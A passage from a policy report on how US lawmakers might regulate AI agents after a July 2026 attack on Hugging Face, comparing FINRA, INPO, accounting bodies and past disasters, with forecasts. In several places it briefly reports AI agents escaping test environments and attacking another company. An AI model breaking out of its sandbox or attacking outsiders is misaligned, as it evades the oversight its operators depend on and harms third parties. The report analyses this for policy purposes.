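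An order could not have created a true copy of FINRA because, Thomas argues, only Congress can make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding. Hassabis's version would also have missed most of what happened in July, because it reviews models before release and most of the agents involved ran on an internal model. Thomas's version of 30 July also covers internal models.

### Expertise, speed and money

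Supporters argue that an industry body could hire better people than a government agency could. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies offer civil servants. Developers could also lend the body staff who know how the models work. Because every developer would have to follow the same rules, none would lose customers by being more careful than its competitors. Thomas notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead".

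Another argument for a private body is that it would be more independent of the president. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can remove the heads of nearly all independent agencies at will. A private body's board would be harder to replace, but this protection is only partial because the agency supervising the body would still answer to the president.

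The claim about speed has mixed support. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. After the Flash Crash, the stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organisations, quickly introduced trading pauses that protected their members, but they and FINRA spent fourteen years on the costly audit trail. An AI body would probably act quickly on rules its members wanted and slowly on others, unless its supervisor could set deadlines. Thomas proposes such deadlines, and would have the supervisor write the rule itself if the body missed one.

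### The record of FINRA and its predecessor

FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members. Congress had authorized bodies like the NASD in 1938. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door".

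The NASD's worst failure came to light in 1994. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market it owned, could quote share prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, and competition might have halved that loss. The SEC found in 1996 that the NASD had known of problems among its dealers but had not acted adequately. It censured the NASD, made it spend $100 million more on enforcement, and required a larger role for outsiders in running it. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

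This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public interest in competitive prices was clear, the NASD had neglected it, and its members profited. But the government was able to correct the problem because it supervised the NASD, and outsiders had been able to find it because the dealers' quotes were public.

FINRA's later record is harder to judge. Bernard Madoff ran a member firm while his Ponzi scheme grew, and neither FINRA nor the NASD caught him. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated tips, so the case doesn't show that an industry body is worse than a government one. Kahn cites better evidence of leniency:

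- Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.
- FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but used it on none of them in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm that works on lawsuits against brokers, thought at least 13 deserved it.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that financial advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as other advisers to commit new misconduct, yet many stayed in the industry. But they could discover this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. On balance, FINRA looks weakly captured at most, since it does a lot of policing but seems too gentle with some of its members.

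FINRA's safeguards may also be weakening. In July 2026 it seemed open to changes that would make it easier for firms to defend themselves and earn credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, though those changes could simply be fairer. More seriously, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the little-known website Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. If that is correct, FINRA is trying to undo a central reform of 1996.

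The Cato Institute argues instead that self-regulatory bodies gradually turn into federal administration under another name, noting that Congress gave the SEC much more control over them in 1975. Courts also push these bodies toward federal control, because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private organizations. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC has reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a product worth billions would need at least as much supervision, which would make it somewhat slower.

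### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the more encouraging precedent. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO also circulates warnings about faults, so other operators would now learn of a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

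INPO can't fine a plant or shut it down. It relies on pressure from other utilities, whose chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting. It also relies on insurance, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. Each utility has a further financial reason to care how the others behave, because they share the cost of a large accident. Under federal law, once damage exceeds the plant's $500 million of insurance, every operator may have to pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs.

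INPO's results seem good. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own rules over the same period, so INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop.

INPO's influence also depends on the NRC. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and its two top executives soon left. Both bodies can miss a serious fault. Neither noticed that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid at Davis-Besse, which workers discovered in 2002.

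In the 1980s most utilities had a local monopoly, so a company lost no customers by telling others about its mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and often regard their methods as secret. Unlike the utilities, they also don't share the cost of one another's accidents. Congress could make every frontier developer help pay when one of them causes a disaster. But such a law would have had little effect on a case like Hugging Face, where the damage was small, so it would also need to require developers to report near misses.

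The regulator would have perhaps a dozen member companies. Thomas thinks this would make them easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 brokers. They could also make private agreements more easily, and would be harder to punish. FINRA can expel a small broker without disturbing the market, but a regulator with a dozen members would hesitate to expel one whose models millions of businesses use.

### How to design around capture

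*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) two days after OpenAI's admission, sets out conditions for the new body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, all fellows at American think tanks, want to split its work in three. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public interest would do the testing. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before 2008.

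They also want any agreement to tie funding to access, including access to internal models, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. Other conditions include rules for handling secret findings, career paths for evaluators that don't lead straight to jobs at a developer, and seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They would certify a developer's procedures and monitoring rather than one test result, because models change so fast.

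The condition on access is probably the most valuable, since a body can't find problems in models it never sees. The funding condition is harder to meet. The CFR article does not identify a source of neutral money, and Congress may not provide it reliably. Thomas would charge companies that rent out computing power, which would pass on the cost. That money would not be fully neutral, because Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also build models. A compulsory levy may be enough regardless of who pays it, as long as no company can reduce its payment after an unwelcome finding.

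In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more sceptical. He accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a substitute for public oversight, and warns against a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense. The 2008 crisis is evidence for his view, particularly on voluntary schemes. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest Wall Street investment banks under a programme they could leave. By September 2008 one had gone bankrupt and two had agreed to emergency sales. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC ran the programme itself, so its failure counts against Hassabis's voluntary first stage more than against industry funding. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly asked Hassabis for a clear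 path from voluntary to mandatory rules.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would avoid creating a new regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that developers already have safety procedures, but no independent party checks whether they follow them. He wants a written standard and outside auditors, as in accounting. The international accounting board was run by the accounting profession when it began in 1973. After pressure from the SEC, it became independent in 2001, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

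Accounting also shows the limits of this approach. Enron had outside auditors, but it paid them, and after its collapse Congress had to create a public board to inspect audit firms. Independent standard-setters have also given in to pressure. In October 2008, European governments demanded that banks be able to avoid reporting some losses, and the international board changed a rule within days, without its usual consultation. Gadinis's proposal could work as part of a larger system, but someone with legal power would still have to inspect the auditors and act on the findings.

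The Cato Institute proposes several small bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, such as cybersecurity or biology. This would limit the damage if developers captured one of them. But an agent that gets out of its test environment and attacks another company doesn't fit neatly into one subject, and developers might look for the most lenient body.

### Do strict rules protect the biggest developers?

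Critics also accuse developers of the opposite, asking for strict rules to keep rivals out. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, suspects that leading AI companies support government regulation because it would protect them from new competitors, and he proposes self-regulation instead. But many of those companies also supported the FINRA model, so self-regulation would not remove the motive he suspects.

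The charge is plausible in principle, since Stigler's theory predicts that companies will seek rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. How uneven the burden is depends on which companies a rule covers. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 1 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion, but two-thirds of the budget of one that spends $30 million. Thomas argues that frontier models are already so expensive to build that compliance costs would hardly matter, and Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier. Both points are reasonable as long as the threshold stays high. But if computing gets cheaper and a threshold based on computing power stays fixed, it will catch smaller and smaller companies, as Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold did with banks. Thomas would let the supervising agency set the threshold, because the regulator's members would have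 an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more likely target. Their developers can't withdraw a model after release, so a rule requiring them to be able to do so would amount to a ban on open-weight models. According to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026), in August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and others. A ban might be justified on security grounds, but it would also remove cheap competitors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

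So far, the evidence that developers are using safety rules to exclude rivals is weak. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would probably have proposed a stricter one. A weak federal law that blocked stronger ones would better fit the more familiar kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules they must follow.

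Developers can also influence a regulator by deciding what it looks at. The Tech Policy Press article *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define which problems count as AI problems. A regulator could be strict about biological weapons and still ignore harms that matter more to most people, such as the loss of jobs or privacy.

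### What would show capture?

If Congress or the White House creates such a body, outsiders could look for these signs:

| What to watch | Sign that developers have softened the rules | Sign that they are shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who the rules cover | Models used only inside a company stay exempt | The threshold falls to small companies with no evidence that their models are dangerous |
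| Tests | The body drops a test soon after a large member fails it | Tests require tools that only the largest members own |
| Release decisions | The body never delays a large member, even after poor results | New companies wait much longer than founding members |
| Penalties | Fines cost less than compliance | Newcomers pay more than founders for the same breach |
| Board | Public members lose their majority | Founders keep permanent seats and newcomers get none |
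| Slowdowns | Members ignore one that independent evaluators recommend | Members agree on one that no independent evaluator asked for, then raise prices |

None of these signs would prove capture on its own. The body might drop a test because newer models had made it obsolete, and a new company might wait longer because its paperwork was poor. The case for capture would be stronger if several signs appeared together, members had lobbied for the changes, and the body could not justify them with evidence.

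Outsiders would not see most signs of capture unless the body published its test results, waiting times, penalties and votes. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which may make utilities more candid, but the public has the NRC's inspections as a check. An AI body with the same secrecy and no equivalent of the NRC could be captured for years before outsiders could show it.

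## What does the record predict for AI agents?

The crashes, collisions and poisonings of the past century show roughly how long governments take to respond to a failure and what they tend to do first, next and last. Both patterns can support predictions about AI agents that are specific enough to test.

### Days from failure to law

The table shows the number of days from each of seven earlier failures to a first measure and to a binding law, and adds the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A first measure is an order, restriction, prosecution, penalty, new public body or signed pledge. Hearings, proposals and guidance do not count. A binding law is a statute, federal rule or federal order that imposes duties on the industry. Lehman Brothers was the investment bank whose bankruptcy began the worst weeks of the 2008 financial crisis.

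| Failure | Clock starts | First measure | Days | Binding law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | 14 October 1937, when officials learned of deaths | Seizures of the medicine | Under 7 | Drug safety statute, 25 June 1938 | 254 |
| Grand Canyon collision | 30 June 1956 | Airways Modernization Board, 14 August 1957 | 410 | Federal Aviation Act, 23 August 1958 | 784 |
| Enron | 2 December 2001 | Indictment of its auditor, 14 March 2002 | 102 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | 240 |
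| Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Curbs on short selling, 17 September 2008 | 2 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010 | Single-stock pauses, 10 June 2010 | 35 | Audit trail rule, 11 July 2012 | 797 |
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | Fine, 16 October 2013 | 441 | Regulation SCI, 19 November 2014 | 840 |
| Uber test car | 18 March 2018 | Arizona's suspension of tests, 26 March 2018 | 8 | Federal crash-reporting order, 29 June 2021 | 1,199 |
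| OpenAI's agents | 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its role | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | 70 | None by 6 December 2026 | 138 so far |

The July signing came 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy (29 days in December 2001, 181 from January to June and 30 in July). The interval for the accord is 70 days (10 in July, 31 in August and 29 in September). OpenAI's admission came 138 days before 6 December (10 days in July, 122 from August to November and 6 in December).

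After the seven earlier failures, the median time was 35 days to a first measure and 784 days to a binding law. The accord took longer than the median first measure, and it is weaker than most of the earlier first measures because it is voluntary. Congress has not passed a statute after 138 days, but this is almost no evidence about whether it will pass one, since none of the seven earlier failures had led to a binding law by then. If Congress matched its pace after Enron, it would pass a law by 18 March 2027. At the median pace, it would pass one by 12 September 2028.

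These figures depend on some debatable choices. The 2010 trading pauses were binding exchange rules, so 35 days could go in both columns for the Flash Crash. Regulation SCI didn't cover brokers like Knight. The choice of starting date matters even more. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act came 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy but only 35 days after WorldCom's admission, and the Federal Aviation Act came 784 days after the Grand Canyon collision but only 95 days after the collision over Maryland. In both cases Congress acted quickly after a later failure, when it already had proposals to work from. For AI agents, the next serious failure may therefore matter more than the one in July.

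### Failures that brought no comparable law

These seven cases are well known partly because governments did something about them. A fairer sample would include failures that led to much less.

In September 2017 Equifax, which keeps credit records, disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on about 147 million Americans. Congress held hearings but passed no general law on data security. In May 2018 it let people freeze their credit records for free, through a clause in an act that also loosened supervision of mid-sized banks. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle federal and state claims.

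Two other digital failures had similar outcomes. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, but Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, but no federal statute followed.

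Four of the seven failures in the table led to a major statute. Adding Equifax, Cambridge Analytica, CrowdStrike and Long-Term Capital Management lowers the share to four in eleven. This is only a rough correction, because choosing other cases would change the share. All four statutes followed either deaths or heavy losses among ordinary people, which is a more useful finding than the share.

None of the five mainly digital failures (the Flash Crash, Knight, Equifax, Cambridge Analytica and CrowdStrike) led to a broad statute, but five cases are too few to rule out a fairly high chance of legislation. If each had an independent chance *p* of producing a statute, the chance of getting none would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 45 per cent.

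States filled part of the gap that Congress left on data breaches. In 2002, after a hacker got into the state's own payroll records, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen. Alabama became the fiftieth state with such a law in 2018. A digital failure by AI agents could plausibly lead to a similar patchwork of state laws, especially as California and New York already have laws on frontier AI developers.

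### The likely sequence

The history suggests a sequence in which officials and companies first adopt narrow controls or pledges, and legislators then take up proposals that specialists had already written. A broad law comes later, mainly if the harm recurs or grows, and exemptions and delays then weaken it. In the table, a broad statute means a federal law that imposes enforceable safety duties on frontier developers or on companies that sell agents generally. The percentages are judgements informed by the cases above.

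| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it | Evidence by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow control or pledge follows within 90 days of the next agent failure that makes national news and harms an outsider | 70% | 90 days pass without a new order, penalty, restriction or pledge | July fits, at 70 days |
| Most main duties in any broad statute come from proposals older than the failure that gets it passed | 85% | Most of them appear in no earlier bill, draft or state law | Mostly fits, but no statute has passed |
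| Congress passes no broad statute before the end of 2027 unless an agent failure first kills someone or costs more than $1 billion | 80% | Congress passes one without such a failure | Consistent, but too early to tell |
| Within five years of a broad statute, Congress or an agency delays or narrows a main duty, or exempts a class of companies from it | 75% | Five years pass with every main duty in force, on time and intact | No statute to judge |

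Only four of the seven earlier failures led to a first measure within 90 days. Including the accord, the count is five of eight, or about 63 per cent. This report gives the first prediction a slightly higher probability because a handful of companies can sign a pledge quickly.

The second prediction is easy to satisfy, because Congress already has so many AI bills that almost any duty will have appeared in one of them. It could still fail, since the most important duty in the 1938 drug law, to provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, was missing from earlier versions of the bill.

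The fourth prediction rests mainly on recent cases. Of the five binding laws in the table adopted since 2000, all except Regulation SCI faced delays, exemptions or cuts within five years. The statutes of 1938 and 1958 held up much better. Weakening would not by itself prove regulatory capture, and the chance that it would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is probably closer to one in three.

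The score so far overstates how well the sequence predicts, because anyone writing the sequence down in December 2026 already knows about the accord and the FRONTIER Act. The act's sponsors had also written most of it before the attack. Only the last two predictions test the sequence, and neither has an outcome yet.

Coffee's curve implies that attention fades after a failure, so the proposals should have weakened during the autumn, but one development fits that prediction badly. In mid-September the proposals did seem stalled. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as essentially shut. Republican Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected neither it nor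 two rival bills to advance. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

No vote on a broad statute followed, but the bills of early December were the strictest so far. Hashim and colleagues describe a shift since the summer from vague statements that something must be done to "concrete bill text". The most likely explanation is that new incidents kept coming to light in September and October, so there was no quiet period, which is when industries usually regain their advantage. If so, the curve may still apply once the disclosures stop.

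### How the kind of harm changes the forecast

If an agent contributed to the deaths of 50 people and investigators established this within weeks, officials would probably stop the system within days, as they did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The chance of a broad statute within two years might be only about 65 per cent, because even deaths do not guarantee a quick law. Congress took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to reform aircraft certification, and it has never passed a statute in response to the Uber death. Regulation would also be most likely to overshoot in this case, as it did with the flying-hours rule after the Colgan crash.

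Financial regulators already have broad powers. If trading agents caused a crash, exchanges could adopt new pauses or order limits within weeks, and the SEC or the CFTC could follow with rules two or three years later. These measures would cover trading but not other uses of agents. The chance of a broad AI statute within two years is perhaps 30 per cent, depending on who loses the money. It would be lower if the losses were confined to professional investors, as at Long-Term Capital Management. It would be higher if millions of people found their bank accounts empty, because the politics would then be more like those after Enron.

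For another purely digital failure, with stolen files and no deaths, a 15 per cent chance seems about right. Lawsuits, settlements and state laws are more likely. A series of such failures could raise the odds, because each would weaken the argument that the last one was a fluke.

All these figures assume that people agree on the cause, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

### Do warning shots work?

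Holly Elmore argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that the default result of a small disaster is "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, and might be expected to see such a disaster as an opportunity.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people are debating end-of-life care instead. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already have an idea of the danger that the event would confirm, recognise the event quickly, and know what to do next. The release of ChatGPT met these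 conditions for Elmore, who left another field and founded PauseAI US months later.

The writer Gwern makes a related objection in a comment quoted in the replies to Elmore's essay, arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people who were not worried can take it as proof that the system is safe.

The July attack supports part of this. Attribution took ten days, far less than in Elmore's scenario, because OpenAI admitted responsibility. But people still disagreed about what the attack meant. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, thought the real lesson was that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Still, the attack produced an accord and several bills as well as confusion. Elmore's advice, to prepare the public and the proposals in advance, is close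 to what already follows from Kingdon's theory.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, gives two historical examples of how governments respond to disasters. Some experts had warned before COVID-19 that laboratories studying dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic. The pandemic killed millions, and researchers still argue over whether a laboratory leak started it, but governments did not agree to ban the riskiest experiments. By contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so, although Iraq had little to do with them. A prepared group can therefore use a disaster to advance its goals even when the connection is weak.

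#### A race that ignores disasters

A more formal argument comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory model first posted in December 2025. Two rivals are racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. Let *V* be its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it and *π* the chance that it is safe. If it isn't safe, both sides suffer a loss *D*. In the simplest version the loser gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

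- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A rival will rush to go first once the payoff from leading is at least as high as the payoff from following. Setting the two payoffs equal cancels the term with *D* and leaves *V* = *I*/*π*, so this threshold does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. But deployment is worth the risk to the leader only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

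Suppose two rivals can each deploy a system for $10 billion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $1,000 billion. The rivals will rush once the prize is worth about $11 billion, although it would have to be worth $122 billion to justify the risk. If a smaller disaster then leads both to believe that a catastrophe would cost $2,000 billion, they will still rush at $11 billion, but the prize would have to be worth $233 billion to justify the risk. The smaller disaster has widened what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each side deploys at an expected loss because it fears losing the race more.

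The result assumes that the follower cannot escape the leader's catastrophe and gains nothing by waiting, and that the disaster changes only the rivals' estimate of *D*. If the rivals instead concluded from the disaster that the system had only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, they would wait until the prize was worth $20 billion, which is a little better but still far too early. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way.

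Tan's model describes what competitors do if nobody changes the rules. It doesn't predict that governments will fail to act, and it gives them a reason to do so. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system doesn't cancel out. In the example above, a penalty of $100 billion would double the rushing point to $22 billion. Tan accepts that a warning shot can work if it leads to this kind of liability or to an agreement to share the winner's gains. The liability provisions in the SAFE AI Act would be a step in that direction, but they apply after harm happens, while Tan wants developers to post the money before deployment.

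#### When disasters led to treaties

Some disasters have produced international agreements quickly. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and 153 days later governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. That was faster than any binding law in the table above. Fallout had crossed many borders, and its origin was clear. Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff had the expertise to draft treaties.

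Without those conditions, serious accidents have led to less international action. The Three Mile Island accident harmed no other country and led to no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement of 2025, and the United States did not join.

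A binding international agreement on AI agents before 2029 looks unlikely unless a failure does visible harm in several countries at once. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Medicare breach crossed a border, but it led to action in Australia and no known treaty talks.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes much faster than banks or aircraft. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over the median delay of 784 days, or about 2.15 years, it would fall by a factor of 11 to 6,600. A law with a fixed threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ calculations, could therefore miss new models as capable as the one that prompted it. Dodd-Frank's threshold had the opposite problem, catching too many banks. Fast progress in AI may also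 shorten the wait for a second failure, after which Congress has tended to act.

Having few frontier developers makes the first steps easier. Six companies could sign the White House accord on one day, which would be impossible for 3,000 brokers. A few factories also make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a government that decided to restrict the largest projects could start with those factories. But small groups lobby well, as Olson's theory predicts, and Barnett expects AI companies to oppose restraint as their wealth and influence grow. Concentration should therefore speed up pledges but not make a strict law more likely.

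The largest difference is that anyone can download some models. An exchange can disconnect a broker whose software goes wrong, and a regulator can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, but a cluster of a few can run it, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. Even when a developer wants to delete a model, nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

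This affects the value of a law more than its timing. After a financial crash, legislators can restore a rule they weakened too much, and it will work about as well as before. A rule on releasing dangerous models that takes effect a year too late may never work for the models already released. The July attack did not involve a downloadable model, so it did little to prepare Congress for this problem.

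Rivalry with China could lead the United States to respond to a failure by speeding up AI development. The essay *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet atomic bombs and missiles, but the satellite made the danger feel real. Within a year Congress passed a law to fund science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. If an agent broke into a foreign power's systems, Congress might similarly respond by building more capable agents for defence.

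The United States and China could still agree to restraint despite their rivalry. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. An AI agreement could also begin with only two parties, since the United States and China lead AI development. But the nuclear inspections came decades after the first atomic bombs, and arguments for competing with China already feature in congressional debates. On balance, the rivalry makes a strict American law somewhat less likely, which is one reason the 65 per cent estimate for a disaster with many deaths isn't higher.

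### Other people's forecasts

Forecasters have generally expected little from Congress, and so far they have been right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* records a final crowd estimate of 1 per cent that a law regulating AI would pass before January 2026, and none did.

In late July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 21 per cent chance for 2026, with 820 forecasters. According to Manifold's question of the same name, the statute or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or user of AI, such as mandatory evaluations or incident reports. The September accord doesn't appear to qualify because it is voluntary. With less than four weeks of the year left, the answer will probably be no, as it usually is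 when the forecast is 21 per cent.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, surveyed 24 American specialists in three rounds in early 2025. The group thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely even within five to ten years, and considered most of the options less feasible by the end than at the start. They saw the most promise in voluntary standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least in strict measures such as mandatory audits. The accord fits that ranking better than the bills of December 2026 do, but the specialists answered more than a year before the July attack, and introducing a bill is far easier than passing one.

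The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government restricted Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already on sale, but it suggests that 25 per cent was too low.

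The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. They gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031. On these estimates, a disaster severe enough to make a broad statute likely is possible in the next few years but not expected.

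Only one of these forecasts directly addresses how much an incident would affect the chance of regulation. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that workshop participants gave a 10 per cent chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025, and a 30 per cent chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the definition of a "moderate catastrophe" required little more than a disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a major power. The tripling is still a useful comparison, because this report's estimates for a broad statute also roughly triple or quadruple when a failure kills many people.

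The workshop also shows that a government can adopt a policy without an incident. Participants gave a 15 per cent chance that the government would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed that requirement by executive order in October 2023, five months after the forecasts appeared, although no AI disaster had happened. President Trump later rescinded the order.
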